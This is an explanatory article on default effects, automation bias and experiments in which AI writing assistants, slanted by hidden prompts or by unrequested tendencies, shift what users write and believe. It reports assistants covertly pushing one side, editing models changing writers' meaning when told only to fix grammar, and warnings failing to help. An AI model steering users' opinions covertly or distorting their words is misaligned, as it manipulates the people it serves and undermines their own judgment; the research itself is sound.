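# How interface defaults and opinionated AI assistants shift user judgment

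## What defaults and suggestions are, and what it means to keep one's judgment

Many email programs, code editors and comment boxes contain an AI assistant that proposes text while the user types. Someone commenting on a news story about a plan to close their town centre to cars might type "I think the plan" and see the grey words "will hurt small shops that depend on passing trade" appear at the cursor. Pressing Tab adds these words to the comment, and typing something else makes them vanish.

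The grey words are an inline suggestion, which is proposed text or code that appears at the cursor and can be accepted with a key. The assistant is opinionated if it produces objections to the plan more often than arguments for it, whether a company told it to object or the tendency came unnoticed from the training data. A default is what happens, or stays in place, if the user does nothing. The default here is that suggestions appear, because the software company shipped the feature switched on and the writer has not turned it off. The suggestion is not strictly a default, because the grey words stay out of the comment if the writer does nothing.

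Older research on defaults and on people who work alongside automated monitors bears on what the writer is likely to do next.

### The default effect

People choose an option more often when it is already selected for them than when they have to select it themselves. The usual example is organ donation. People must register to become donors under an opt-in law, but are donors under an opt-out law unless they object. Johnson and Goldstein compared European countries in 2003 and found that at most 28% of people counted as consenting in each opt-in country, against at least 86% in each opt-out country. They also asked 161 people online to imagine moving to a new state, where they could change their donor status with a mouse click. In that study, 42% agreed to donate with an opt-in default, compared with 82% with an opt-out default and 79% with no default.

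Registering consent does not guarantee a transplant, however. *Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults* (Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues, 2025) compared six countries that switched to opt-out between 2000 and 2023 with 18 that kept opt-in. Deceased donors rose by 7%, a change too small to distinguish from chance, while living donors fell by 29%. In the paper's surveys and experiments, people under opt-out were more likely to believe that there were already enough organs, which partly explained why they were less willing to donate while alive. A default can thus greatly change the choices people record but have a much smaller effect, or an unwanted one, on what they do afterwards. The same caution applies to an AI assistant's acceptance rate, the number of suggestions accepted divided by the number shown.

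The standard pooled estimate of the default effect comes from *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019), which combined 58 datasets with 73,675 participants. The average effect was d = 0.68, where d is the difference between two groups measured in standard deviations. In studies with a yes-or-no choice, the default shifted choices by about 27 percentage points. Results varied widely, with 46 of the 58 clearly positive, ten indistinguishable from zero and two showing the opposite effect. Every study compared opt-in with opt-out, so the estimate does not apply to grey suggested text that a writer must actively accept.

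What may carry over is the explanation. Researchers usually give three reasons why defaults work, and each has a counterpart in the comment box:

- Keeping the default saves effort. One press of Tab replaces the typing of a dozen words, and also the work of thinking of them.
- People read a default as a recommendation from whoever set it. A writer may take the grey words for what a well-informed person would say next.
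- The default becomes the reference point, so that any other option looks like a departure from it and its drawbacks weigh more. Once a sentence is on the screen, the writer compares their own half-formed wording with it.

Jachimowicz and colleagues had two trained coders rate how strongly each study's design would trigger each of these mechanisms. Effects were larger where the default looked like an endorsement or like the status quo. Saved effort made no measurable difference, but the researchers warn against reading much into that, because few of the studies varied effort. Real policies do vary it. Chile, for example, once replaced a tick-box for refusing organ donation with a notarised statement. One-key suggestions also change the effort involved, so the null result is weak evidence about AI assistants.

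Researchers dispute the size of these effects. A default is one kind of nudge, a change in how options are presented that forbids nothing and barely alters incentives. In 2022 Mertens and colleagues pooled 447 effects of nudges of all kinds and reported an average of d = 0.43. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the same data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, correcting for the tendency of positive results to be published more often than null results. The average fell to 0.04. For "structure" nudges, the category that includes defaults, they estimated 0.12, with a plausible range from zero to 0.43, and the evidence was inconclusive about whether there was any effect. The paper's title is therefore stronger than its result for defaults.

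Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) also found average effects near zero in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, but they named defaults as one of the few exceptions to the claim in their title. Jachimowicz and colleagues had run their own check for missing studies and found that, if anything, the missing studies were ones with large effects rather than small ones, though such checks are unreliable when results vary this much.

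The corrections are also disputed. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) points out that the correcting models assume a symmetrical spread of true effects. If the centre of that spread is near zero, the models imply many unpublished negative effects. The published record would look the same if most nudges did little and a few did a lot. In *Meaningless Means #1*, Joe, Leif and Uri (2022) doubt that any average over such studies means much, since the largest food-choice "nudge" in the set was serving people bigger plates of pasta.

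It seems safest to conclude that defaults usually have an effect, but that nobody can predict its size from the average. In *Generalizability of choice architecture interventions*, Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues (2025) report that one default experiment repeated in 11 groups of participants gave effects from about 0.2 to 0.9. They also cite a trial in which posting patients a pre-booked colonoscopy appointment lowered attendance. The effect may depend partly on how much time people have. In the experiments in *The Limits of Defaults*, defaults influenced people more when they had to decide quickly, and little or not at all when they had longer. Inline suggestions appear as grey text in the middle of a sentence, when few writers stop to deliberate, so if this finding extends to them, they are among the stronger defaults.

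### Automation bias

Research on defaults covers choices that have no right answer, or none that the experimenter knows, while research on automation covers cases where the machine is plainly wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or overlook problems it fails to flag, instead of checking for oneself.

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people's errors in a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the system and recommended actions. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched a map and a set of gauges, and they had to press the correct button whenever an event occurred. Half had an automated aid that announced each event and told them what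 to do. The experimenters told this half that the aid could be wrong but the instruments were always right.

In six of 100 events, the aid stayed silent when it should have given a prompt. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six events, and students without it missed 0.18. These are errors of omission, in which a person fails to notice a problem because the machine has not flagged it. On six other events, the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, and students followed it an average of 3.92 times. These are errors of commission, in which a person acts on the machine's advice without checking it or in spite of contrary evidence. Only one student made no errors of commission, and nearly a quarter made all six.

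The students who used the aid underestimated its reliability, putting it at about 82% when it was right 94% of the time, yet they still made errors by following it. Blind faith therefore does not explain their errors, which is a reason to measure what people do with an assistant and not only how much they claim to trust it.

An assistant can raise a user's average result while weakening the user's own checking. The abstract of the 1999 article reports that the unaided students did better, and they clearly did on the events where the aid failed. Across all 100 events in the NASA report, though, the aided students gave more correct responses (88.67 against 83.68), because the aid was right on many events and helped them there.

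Both errors can occur in the comment box. A writer who presses Tab to accept a made-up figure for shop closures commits an error of commission. If the assistant never suggests anything about air quality, and a writer who would have raised it unaided leaves it out, that resembles an error of omission. This is much harder to catch because nothing on the screen is false. Research on AI systems tends to concentrate on errors of commission under the name of overreliance, which means accepting AI output when it is wrong.

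### Capability, configured behaviour and interface

If the newspaper that runs the comment box wanted to know why its readers' comments had begun to sound alike or lean one way, it could change three things.

It could replace the model with a stronger one and keep the instructions and the grey text as they were. That changes capability, how well the model can perform tasks. The suggestions might become more fluent and better informed about the town. (In practice a new model also arrives with its own training in manner and tone, so a clean swap is difficult.)

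Adding a hidden line to the prompt that tells the assistant to favour the car ban would change its configured behaviour, even if the model and the grey text stayed the same. Configured behaviour is the stance and manner that a model gets from hidden prompts or from post-training, when developers shape how a finished model responds. Jakesch and colleagues tested this kind of change in a 2023 experiment.

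Or it could keep the model and the prompt but show the assistant's text only after the writer has finished a draft and asked for comments. That changes the interface, which determines when, where and in what form the output reaches the user, and what the user must do to accept or reject it. Making people produce their own answer first is a cognitive forcing function, an interface step that makes them think before they can accept the AI's answer.

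*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) similarly sorts the causes of overreliance into characteristics of the model, the design of the system around it, and the user's own habits and limits. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users and flatter them, belongs to the first group, and added friction belongs to the second. The first group also includes current models' inability to express uncertainty reliably. That inability is at least partly a lack of skill, while sycophancy comes from how developers trained the model to behave, so separating capability from configured behaviour splits the first group in two.

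The split matters because the hidden line in the prompt fits neither design nor capability, since it changes neither how the text reaches the writer nor what the model can do. If those are the only two categories, one person will attribute the line's effect to design, because a product team wrote it, and another to capability, because the model produced the words. Each will then choose the wrong remedy. Moving the suggestions to a side panel may weaken the slant but leaves it in the text, and a more capable model with the same instruction may produce more persuasive arguments for the car ban.

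Experiments also need to separate the model's configured behaviour from the interface. A model that writes "there is no doubt that" expresses certainty through its behaviour, while a coloured bar showing the chance of error expresses it through the interface. An experimenter who changes both at once cannot tell which one influenced the participants.

### How to tell whether judgment survives

People who agree with an assistant might have reached the same answer alone, so agreement is weak evidence that the assistant changed their judgment. Researchers have four better measures, which can give conflicting results for the same tool.

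Studies of opinions usually measure attitude shift. After the writer finishes the comment, the experimenter asks for their opinion of the car ban and compares it with the opinions of people who wrote without the assistant, or with the opinion the writer gave beforehand. The experimenter doesn't need to know whether the ban is a good idea, but for the same reason, the measure can't distinguish a writer who was persuaded by a good argument from one whose opinion drifted without one.

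In yes-or-no decisions, a person's evidence threshold is how much evidence they demand before saying yes. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of such decisions, calls this threshold the criterion, c, and treats it separately from the ability to tell the cases apart. For example, a moderator might remove only flagrant insults when working alone, but also remove borderline remarks once a tool has flagged them. The moderator's threshold has then dropped, even if they can still recognize insults as well as before. Because a flag from an accurate tool is itself some evidence, the drop is a mistake only when it exceeds what the tool's record justifies.

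If a task has right answers, an experimenter can plant errors in the AI's advice and count how many the user catches. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies built around this idea. It describes appropriate reliance as telling correct AI advice from incorrect and acting on the difference, so rejecting good advice is a failure, as is accepting bad advice. Most of the studies ask participants for an answer before showing them the AI's advice, so that researchers can measure what the advice changed. Grey text, by contrast, appears before the writer has an answer of their own. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, so they are weaker evidence about professionals.

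The last measure is how well people perform later, without the AI. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish overreliance, a failure in a single instance, from overdependence, a pattern of handing over work one could do oneself. A user might catch every planted error this month and still write or reason less well alone a year later. The researchers accept that becoming slower at mental arithmetic by using a reliable calculator may do little harm. They worry more about the loss of writing and critical reasoning skills, which people need to check the AI's work.

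None of these measures should count every change of mind as a loss. If the grey words mention a delivery problem that the writer had overlooked, and the writer thinks it over and turns against the car ban, they have still used their own judgment. *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications* (Dung, 2025) distinguishes nudging from informing and persuading. Dung collects several objections to nudges, including that they influence decisions in ways that bypass reasoning and that they can lead people to choices that do not reflect what they want. The review *Emotion Beyond Bias* suggests that a person's susceptibility to a nudge also depends on whether they already wanted the option.

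Displacement is a change that the writer's own reasons do not explain. An experimenter can partly test for it by giving one group of writers an assistant that favours the car ban and another group an assistant that opposes it. If each group moves towards its own assistant's position, they cannot all be converging on the stronger case. Some of the writers may still have reasoned well from the arguments they saw, but those arguments came from only one side, chosen by the person who wrote the hidden prompt.

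## Experiments in which people write with a biased assistant

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) tested two biased writing assistants, one arguing that social media is good for society and the other that it is bad.

Earlier experiments had mostly looked at what people wrote, not what they believed afterwards. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), a paper on gender bias in word-by-word suggestions, describes an experiment in which people wrote more positive reviews with a positively skewed model and more negative reviews with a negatively skewed one. In another, listed in the US National Science Foundation's public repository, 200 people introduced themselves online with help from an assistant that researchers had trained to favour one of three topics: interests, work or hospitality. The results suggested that such assistants may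 change the topics people talk about. But these experiments leave open whether suggestions change opinions, since someone may write a cheerful review or a paragraph about their job only because that is easiest.

### Two assistants with opposite slants

Jakesch and colleagues recruited 1,506 US adults through Prolific, a website for paid research studies. Each participant saw a mock Reddit discussion and had to reply in at least five sentences. A control group of 507 wrote unaided, 508 wrote with the assistant that favoured social media, and 491 wrote with the one critical of it.

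Both assistants ran on GPT-3, an OpenAI language model. When a writer stopped typing for 750 milliseconds, the editor requested a suggestion, and grey text began to appear about 1.5 seconds after the pause began. The text appeared letter by letter, as if a co-author were typing, until it was at least two sentences long. Pressing Tab accepted one word, so accepting a whole sentence took many presses.

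The software slanted the suggestions by placing a hidden instruction before the participant's text when sending it to the model. The instruction was to explain why social media is good for society or, in the other group, why it is bad. This worked until a writer argued strongly for the opposite side. GPT-3 predicts likely next words, and after several sentences condemning social media, another condemnation is likely, so the suggestions drifted towards the writer's own view. To prevent this, the researchers inserted a second instruction just before the writer's latest sentence, telling the model to write one more sentence supporting the intended side.

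In a sample of the suggestions, independent raters judged that 86% of the full sentences supported the intended view, compared with 62% of the suggestions that completed a sentence the writer had already started.

The researchers needed a second prompt to keep the assistant disagreeing with writers, which limits how far the result applies to ordinary products. With only the first prompt, the model tended to echo writers who were committed to a view, which might strengthen their opinion but would be unlikely to reverse it.

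Another 500 people judged the finished posts sentence by sentence. In the control group, 28% of sentences argued that social media is good and 38% that it is bad. The favourable assistant multiplied the odds of a favourable sentence by 2.04 (95% confidence interval 1.83 to 2.30), and the critical assistant doubled the odds of a critical one. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so doubling them raises 28% to about 44%.

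On average, participants wrote 63% of their sentences without any help, wrote 25% jointly with the model, and took 11.5% entirely from its suggestions. About a quarter accepted no suggestions, while one in ten let the model write more than three-quarters of the post. Most of these paid participants, then, were not simply pressing Tab to finish sooner.

The assistant's slant had a larger effect on people who wrote quickly, but it also affected those who took longer. The researchers scored each post from −1 (social media is bad) to 1 (it is good), and the average gap between an assisted group and the control group was 0.29, or d = 0.5. The gap was 0.38 among people who finished in under 160 seconds and 0.20 among those who took four to six minutes. The researchers didn't assign these writing times, and accepting suggestions itself makes writing faster, so the comparison can't show that more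 time would protect a given writer.

In the later survey, 45% of people who had used the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. Both groups of assistant users moved towards the view their assistant favoured, by d = 0.22 for the favourable assistant and d = 0.19 for the critical one. These shifts were less than half the size of the effect on the posts people wrote.

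Few participants noticed the assistant's bias. Only 10% of those who already agreed with their assistant said its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable, compared with 30% of those who disagreed with it. More than half of those who disagreed still called the suggestions balanced. About a third of the people who agreed with the assistant, and a fifth of those who disagreed, thought it had influenced their argument.

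These comparisons between agreeing and disagreeing writers rest on a weak measure. The researchers waited until the end to ask participants what they had believed before the discussion, because people who have just stated a view may feel committed to it. The assistants also shifted these recollections, by 14% of a standard deviation, so some people the assistant had persuaded were probably counted as having agreed with it all along. The main results do not depend on this question, because the researchers assigned the assistants at random.

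All the assisted writers used the same interface, and the control group had no assistant. The experiment therefore isolates the effect of which way the assistant was configured to lean, but it cannot separate the effect of the arguments from that of their presentation on the screen. Jakesch and colleagues suspected that the interface mattered too. To test that, they needed a group that saw the same arguments in another form.

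### The same arguments as a list

Several of the same researchers added this group in a follow-up, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. They ran two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people in total. Dolan (2026) describes both experiments for the psychology news site PsyPost in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

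In one experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardized testing in education. Some wrote alone. Others could press Tab to insert suggested phrases of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had instructed to favour standardized tests. The rest read a static list of the AI's arguments and then wrote without suggestions. Everyone then answered a survey that mixed the question about testing with questions on unrelated topics.

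People who wrote with the slanted suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than the control group. The scale ran from 1 ("no") through 3 ("not sure") to 5 ("yes"), according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. The half point is an average, so most people may have moved a little, or a minority may have moved a long way.

The list of arguments had a weaker effect than the live suggestions. Both groups saw arguments with the same source and slant, so the difference must come from how the arguments reached the writer. In Asia Business Daily's *AI Editing Changes Thinking Too... Warnings About Biased Writing Prove Ineffective*, Choi Kiyeong, a former engineering professor at Seoul National University, found it unsurprising that AI can persuade people, given how easily eloquent speakers do so, but interesting that live suggestions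 had a stronger effect than static text.

It is much harder to say which feature of the interface was responsible, because the two groups differed in several ways. One group saw a list of arguments for standardized testing once, before writing, when they may not yet have been looking for anything to say. The other group saw suggestions during pauses, when writers are often stuck for the next point, and might meet the same case repeatedly in different forms. The suggestions also continued the writer's own sentence. Someone who had typed "Universities need a fair way to" might see an ending that made standardized tests the natural answer, whereas a reader of the list would have to remember a general point and fit it in. Finally, writers could add a suggestion to their text by pressing a key, which the list did not allow.

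The paper's abstract attributes part of the influence to this last feature, arguing that assistants lead people to incorporate biased viewpoints into their own writing. An earlier version of the abstract, under the title *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, concluded only that the information in the suggestions does not fully explain their influence. The comparison with the list better supports this narrower claim. An experimenter could test the broader claim by showing the same phrases at the same moments in a margin, with no key to insert them. If people's opinions moved just as far, timing and relevance would be the more likely causes.

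About 30% of the assisted writers in the testing experiment accepted none of the AI's words, and Dolan reports that their attitudes shifted too. This also makes accepting suggestions with the Tab key look less important. These writers chose to refuse the suggestions, so comparing them with the whole control group is not randomised. In the 2023 experiment, though, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted less of its text. If the same was true here, the refusers started out further from the AI's position than average, and the comparison would understate their shift. They may still have taken up the assistant's points in their own words, which would not be reflected in their acceptance rate of zero.

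### Five topics, earlier opinions and failed warnings

Jakesch and colleagues limited the 2023 experiment to one topic, chosen partly because few people hold entrenched views about it, and wrote that stronger opinions might be harder to move. The other 2026 experiment tested harder cases, with 1,097 people writing about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. In an example from Science News, a participant typed "In my view" and the AI continued that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment.

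The researchers asked for participants' opinions weeks before the writing task, so that few would feel bound by their earlier answers. This also avoided the problem with recalled opinions. The suggestions came from GPT-4 and leaned conservative on some topics and liberal on others. Participants who saw them moved from their earlier positions towards the assistant's, while the control group did not, so a general drift to the left or right between the two surveys can't account for the result.

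The assistant argued for only one side of each topic, so this experiment lacks the two opposed groups of the 2023 study. Some participants may have changed their minds because they read a good argument that was new to them. The list arm addresses this possibility for standardized testing, but the other four topics had no such arm.

The researchers also tested whether knowing about the slant protects people from it. They warned some participants before the writing task and told others about the bias immediately afterwards. Neither reduced the attitude shift. "Nothing helped," co-author Mor Naaman said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the team had expected the advance warning to work, partly because similar measures have had some success against misinformation.

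The warning may have failed because bias differs from misinformation. Someone who expects false claims can check them, but most arguments for or against fracking are not false. A warning that an assistant leans one way does not supply the arguments the assistant left out. People may also have found the warning hard to apply, since Science News reports that about three-quarters of those who had AI help described the suggestions as "reasonable and balanced".

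Williams-Ceci suggested that warnings might have to appear in the moment, next to the biased text. But the results so far suggest that labelling the assistant matters less than changing how it presents its arguments. The same arguments had less influence when presented as a list, while adding warnings but keeping the inline suggestions had no clear effect.

### How well the findings hold up

Participants may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find and answered accordingly, a problem known as demand effects. In the 2023 study, only about 14% said that the study might be about the assistant's effect on opinions. Jakesch and colleagues argued that people who did not notice the slant could hardly have been playing along with it. This is reasonable, but people can respond to cues that they would not mention in a questionnaire. The 2026 design addresses the problem better, because unrelated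 questions surrounded the important one and a participant who wanted to match earlier answers would have had to remember them for weeks. The results of the warnings also count against demand effects. Telling people that an assistant is biased hints that they ought to resist it, so participants who were trying to please the researchers should have shifted less when warned, but the warnings did not reduce the shift.

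The results may not apply to writing that matters more to the writer. Jakesch and colleagues paid participants $1.50 for a task that took about six minutes, and nothing in their lives depended on the post. People writing under their own name to colleagues or neighbours might read suggestions more critically. They might also be busier and read them less critically, and the experiments offer little evidence about which effect would be stronger. Six in ten participants in the 2023 study leaned liberal, but random assignment spread them across all three groups.

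The effects appeared with GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so they probably did not depend on a flaw in one model. The experiments' topics and measures differ too much to show whether stronger models have larger effects. By the end of 2026, all three models were several generations behind the best systems. A newer model might follow a hidden instruction more reliably, without the second prompt that GPT-3 needed. It might also write better arguments, which could persuade more people or make the slant easier to spot.

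Nobody knows how long the shift lasts. Participants gave their final opinions soon after writing, and Jakesch and colleagues thought the change was probably temporary. They also pointed out that participants used the assistant once, while people use real ones every day, so a small effect might build up. Naaman told Science News that to change the outcome of an election "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania". That would require the shifted opinions to last until polling day and change votes, and the experiments measured neither.

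Jakesch, Bhat, Zalmanson and Naaman co-wrote both papers and have produced most of the evidence on attitudes. In *Writing with AI Can Reduce Gender Bias in Hiring Evaluations*, Liu, Lee and Bai (2026) of the University of Chicago ran the nearest thing to an independent test, using slanted suggestions for a purpose that many people would welcome. They asked 672 participants to assess John and Jennifer, two equally qualified applicants for a financial analyst job. The GPT-4o autocomplete tool always offered neutral phrases about John. For Jennifer, it offered neutral phrases to one group, stereotypically feminine traits such as friendliness to another, and stereotypically masculine traits such as decisiveness to a third.

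Participants who saw the masculine traits rated Jennifer as more competent and chose her more often to lead a difficult project. They were also less keen to work with her, which Liu and colleagues interpret as a possible backlash against women who depart from the stereotype. This group showed no salary gap in John's favour, unlike the other two. The hiring decision did not change significantly, and participants in every group preferred John overall. People who saw or accepted more suggestions did not make measurably different decisions from those who saw or accepted fewer. The 2026 attitude experiments also found that influence was not tied to accepting suggestions.

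This is a partial replication at best. Suggestions appeared only when participants pressed Tab, which they had to do at least eight times. Their written evaluations stayed on the screen while they rated the candidates, so the ratings may partly reflect what they had written. The researchers had also altered the supervisor's letter about Jennifer that the model received, so that it stressed either her warmth or her competence. Participants could no longer see the résumés while writing, so they could have mistaken a suggestion for something they had read about her. Some of the effect may therefore come from new information about Jennifer rather than from co-writing.

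The objection that the slant was deliberately strong is harder to answer. Jakesch and colleagues used a strong slant to find out what such an assistant could do, and accepted that most products would be milder. Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) defend the practice in *Reactive Writers*, a later study of the writing process, which found that people turn from producing ideas to reacting to the AI's. They call the openly opinionated assistant an analytic extreme that makes the process easier to observe, and argue that people weigh up suggestions in the same way whether the bias is open or hidden. Even if they are right about the process, neither attitude study compared a strong slant with a weak one, so the results can't show how much a mild slant would shift attitudes.

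### Slants that nobody asked for

Researchers have also studied assistants that were not instructed to take sides. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 people in India and 58 in the United States to write in English about their favourite food, celebrity and festival, and to draft an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. About half the Americans and 36 of the Indians saw grey inline suggestions from GPT-4o, which appeared about 0.6 seconds after they stopped typing.

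The suggestions saved time for both nationalities, but more for the Americans. They also made the Indian participants write more like Americans, and not only in their choice of subject. Indian writers with suggestions tended to describe their own food and festivals as a Western visitor might. The experiment is small, with between 24 and 36 people in each group, and it measured writing, not beliefs. But its autocomplete interface is close to those in real products, and users of such an interface have nowhere to ask for text suited to an Indian reader, as they could with a chatbot. Agarwal and colleagues note that Chrome and Edge turn autocomplete on by default.

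A more recent audit suggests that newer models still have this problem. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine language models, including OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, to improve human-written posts on contested topics while preserving each post's voice and meaning. An automatic scoring system then rated each version from "against" to "in favour". The edits shifted posts in consistent directions, such as towards gun control and against atheism, and these directions were largely similar across models from different companies.

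The way the models shifted posts when editing them was only loosely related to the views they expressed when the researchers asked directly (r = 0.41). On atheism, the models expressed a favourable view but made other people's posts less favourable. A company that checked its assistant by asking for its opinions would miss this. Tsirtsis and colleagues also built a mathematical model of a social network in which everyone reads AI-edited posts, and found that small slants can grow as people respond to one another. No human writers took part in their study, so nobody could reject an edit.

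Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, asked 1,501 UK adults to write paragraphs on political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote a paragraph based on the participant's rating of the proposal, their bullet points or their full text, which the participant could then edit to reflect their opinion. Participants changed only 23% of these paragraphs, mostly in small ways, and preferred the AI's version to their own in 63% of cases.

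Readers, who did not know which paragraphs involved AI, judged the writers of the AI versions to be more extreme in their opinions (by 4.5 points out of 100) and more confident (by 7.8). The model misrepresented writers more when it had less material from them. Across 20 rating scales, the average distortion was 10.5 points when the model had only a numerical rating of the writer's agreement, and 4.8 when it rewrote a full paragraph. The input an interface asks for can therefore change how well the text represents the user, even with the same model.

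Every participant in this study wrote a paragraph before seeing the AI's. Naaman follows a similar rule, and told Science News that writing down one's thoughts first at least ensures that the initial idea is one's own. Röttger and colleagues' results suggest that this protection is limited. Participants could compare their own version with the AI's, and most chose the AI's, although they generally disliked the idea of AI making their political views look more extreme.

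Warnings did little here as well. In a follow-up with 669 writers, some had to acknowledge a pop-up warning before editing and again before choosing a version. For some of them, the warning said that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. Writers who saw a warning edited no more often than those who did not, and they preferred the AI's text about as often. The pop-ups appeared closer to the decision than a warning at the start of a task would, but they did not point to a particular sentence.

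Assistants that haven't been set up to favour a side can also move people towards neutral positions. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness and gave 55 of them a chat assistant. Heavy users wrote nearly 70% more essays that took neither side. But participants chose how much to use the assistant, and those with no firm opinion may have been the ones who asked it for a whole essay.

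The same paper contains a test without this weakness. The researchers took 86 student essays from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and had three models revise them using feedback from human experts. The models changed the meaning considerably, even when told to correct only the grammar, and moved the essays in the same direction. One student had written that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars. A model told to correct only the grammar added that the country would be ready once it could introduce them efficiently.

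The study that found greater extremity and the one that found greater neutrality can both be right. Röttger and colleagues' models always received the writer's position and could amplify it, while a request for an essay on money and happiness may contain no position. None of these four studies reports whether the writers' own opinions changed, and the experiments that did find attitude shifts used slants that researchers had written into the prompt. An unsteered assistant plausibly shifts its users' beliefs too, but this is an inference from the two kinds of evidence.

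## How suggestions change the way people write

The experiments with biased assistants measured what people wrote and what they believed afterwards, but not how they wrote. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat and colleagues studied that process by interviewing 19 people about a writing session each had just finished. They also analysed keystroke logs from 1,291 of the 1,506 sessions in the 2023 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, excluding faulty records and sessions with unusual timings.

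The researchers recruited interviewees in the US and UK through Prolific and had them write about the effect of social media on society. As in 2023, the interviewees used a GPT-3 assistant that argued for one side and offered text when they paused for a second or two. They then joined a video call in which the interviewer replayed their writing and the suggestions as they had appeared. The interviewer stopped the replay at moments such as the arrival of a suggestion and asked what they had been thinking.

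### From having ideas to judging them

In older psychological models of writing, a writer searches memory for something to say and then puts it into words. The interviewees began this way. One remembered making friends during the pandemic, and another thought of his wife, who had lost friends in political fights on social media. When they stopped to work out the next sentence, a suggestion appeared in grey text.

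Bhat and colleagues use the term "attention capture" for the way suggestions draw writers away from their own thoughts. The assistant offers text when a writer stops typing, but writers often pause to think, and the software can't detect whether a writer is thinking or stuck. "Now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence," said one interviewee, a trained writer who started typing fast enough to keep suggestions from appearing. Another was halfway through framing a sentence when the assistant offered a different one.

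Writers decide whether to keep a suggestion mainly by checking whether they agree with it. The researchers call this agreement-governed inclusion. One interviewee had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but was using the assistant that was critical of it, and accepted its points about fake news, mental health and harassment because "they weren't wrong". Others accepted sentences that merely did not contradict what they meant to say.

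Good prose also helped get suggestions accepted. One interviewee thought they read as if written by someone who had researched the subject, and after about four sentences began pressing Tab to accept them without reading to the end. This fits the 2023 survey, in which only 15% of the people who disagreed with their assistant said that it lacked knowledge or expertise.

The last step is post-hoc personalisation, in which writers adapt the text to themselves. An interviewee who accepted "overall, social media is good for society" deleted "overall" because they were unsure whether the benefits outweighed the harms, although to a reader the shorter sentence is, if anything, more sweeping. The same writer added personal experience after accepted sentences to explain why they were true. Writers also reacted to suggestions they rejected. Two who disliked a favourable suggestion rebutted it, expressing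 their own opinion on a subject the assistant had supplied.

Bhat and colleagues call this pattern reactive writing. Instead of asking "what do I think about this?", the writer asks "do I agree with this suggestion?", which can lead an honest person to write a different comment. For example, a resident asked what they think of a plan to close the town centre to cars might write about the bus that never comes on time. If an assistant suggests that the plan will hurt small shops, the same resident might decide that it probably will and write about shops instead. They would believe what they wrote, but the comment would leave out their concern about the bus.

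Suggestions can still skew what people write when they accept only those they agree with, because most people agree with points on both sides of a question. Someone can believe that social media keeps families in touch and also that it spreads lies. If an assistant suggests only sentences about the spread of lies, this person can check each one carefully, accept only what they believe, and still finish with a one-sided post.

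The interviews are limited evidence for this account. Watching a replay reminds people what they did, but they still have to reconstruct what they were thinking, and may give a reason that occurred to them only during the call. Many of the interviewer's questions were about the suggestions ("What did this suggestion make you think?"), which encourages people to emphasize them in their answers. Nobody who had written unaided was interviewed, so the claim that suggestions displace a writer's own ideas rests on a comparison with textbook models of writing.

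Three of the 19 people did not fit this pattern and found the assistant mainly intrusive, because of its opinions, style or lack of originality. The topic may also have made agreement unusually easy, because nearly everyone has heard the standard arguments about social media and can check them against their own life. People writing about something unfamiliar would have less to check a suggestion against, and people with firm convictions might reject more suggestions.

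### Time and topics in the keystroke logs

The logs come from many more people and include a control group. Bhat and colleagues found that the assistant saved less time than the amount of text it supplied would suggest, which would be expected if reading suggestions takes up time that writers would otherwise spend composing. On average, assisted writers took about 31% of their text from the AI but finished only about 7.5% sooner, in 248 to 250 seconds against 269 for the control group. A few heavy users affect medians less than averages. The median assisted writer accepted 28 words of a 112-word post and finished about 10% sooner than the median unaided writer.

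Assisted writers had a suggestion on screen for 109 to 112 seconds. Because unaided writers also pause, the researchers simulated when suggestions would have appeared in the control sessions and found that they would have been on screen for 72 seconds. They attribute the difference of 37 to 42 seconds to evaluating suggestions. They consider this a minimum, since assisted writers may also have been reading suggestions during pauses that unaided writers used for planning.

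Outside the periods when a real or simulated suggestion was on screen, unaided writers spent 197 seconds and assisted writers about 140. This 29% reduction is close to the share of text that assisted writers accepted. The assistant therefore seems to have reduced typing about as much as one would expect, but writers then spent two-thirds of the time saved on longer pauses.

Some of those pauses may not have been evaluation. Each press of Tab accepted only one word, so a long suggestion stayed on screen while the writer accepted it. The test of the time difference also has 1,512 degrees of freedom, which implies more sessions than the 1,291 in the analysis, or even the 1,506 in the original experiment, and the paper does not explain why. This discrepancy might affect the reported precision of the difference in average times, but not the difference itself.

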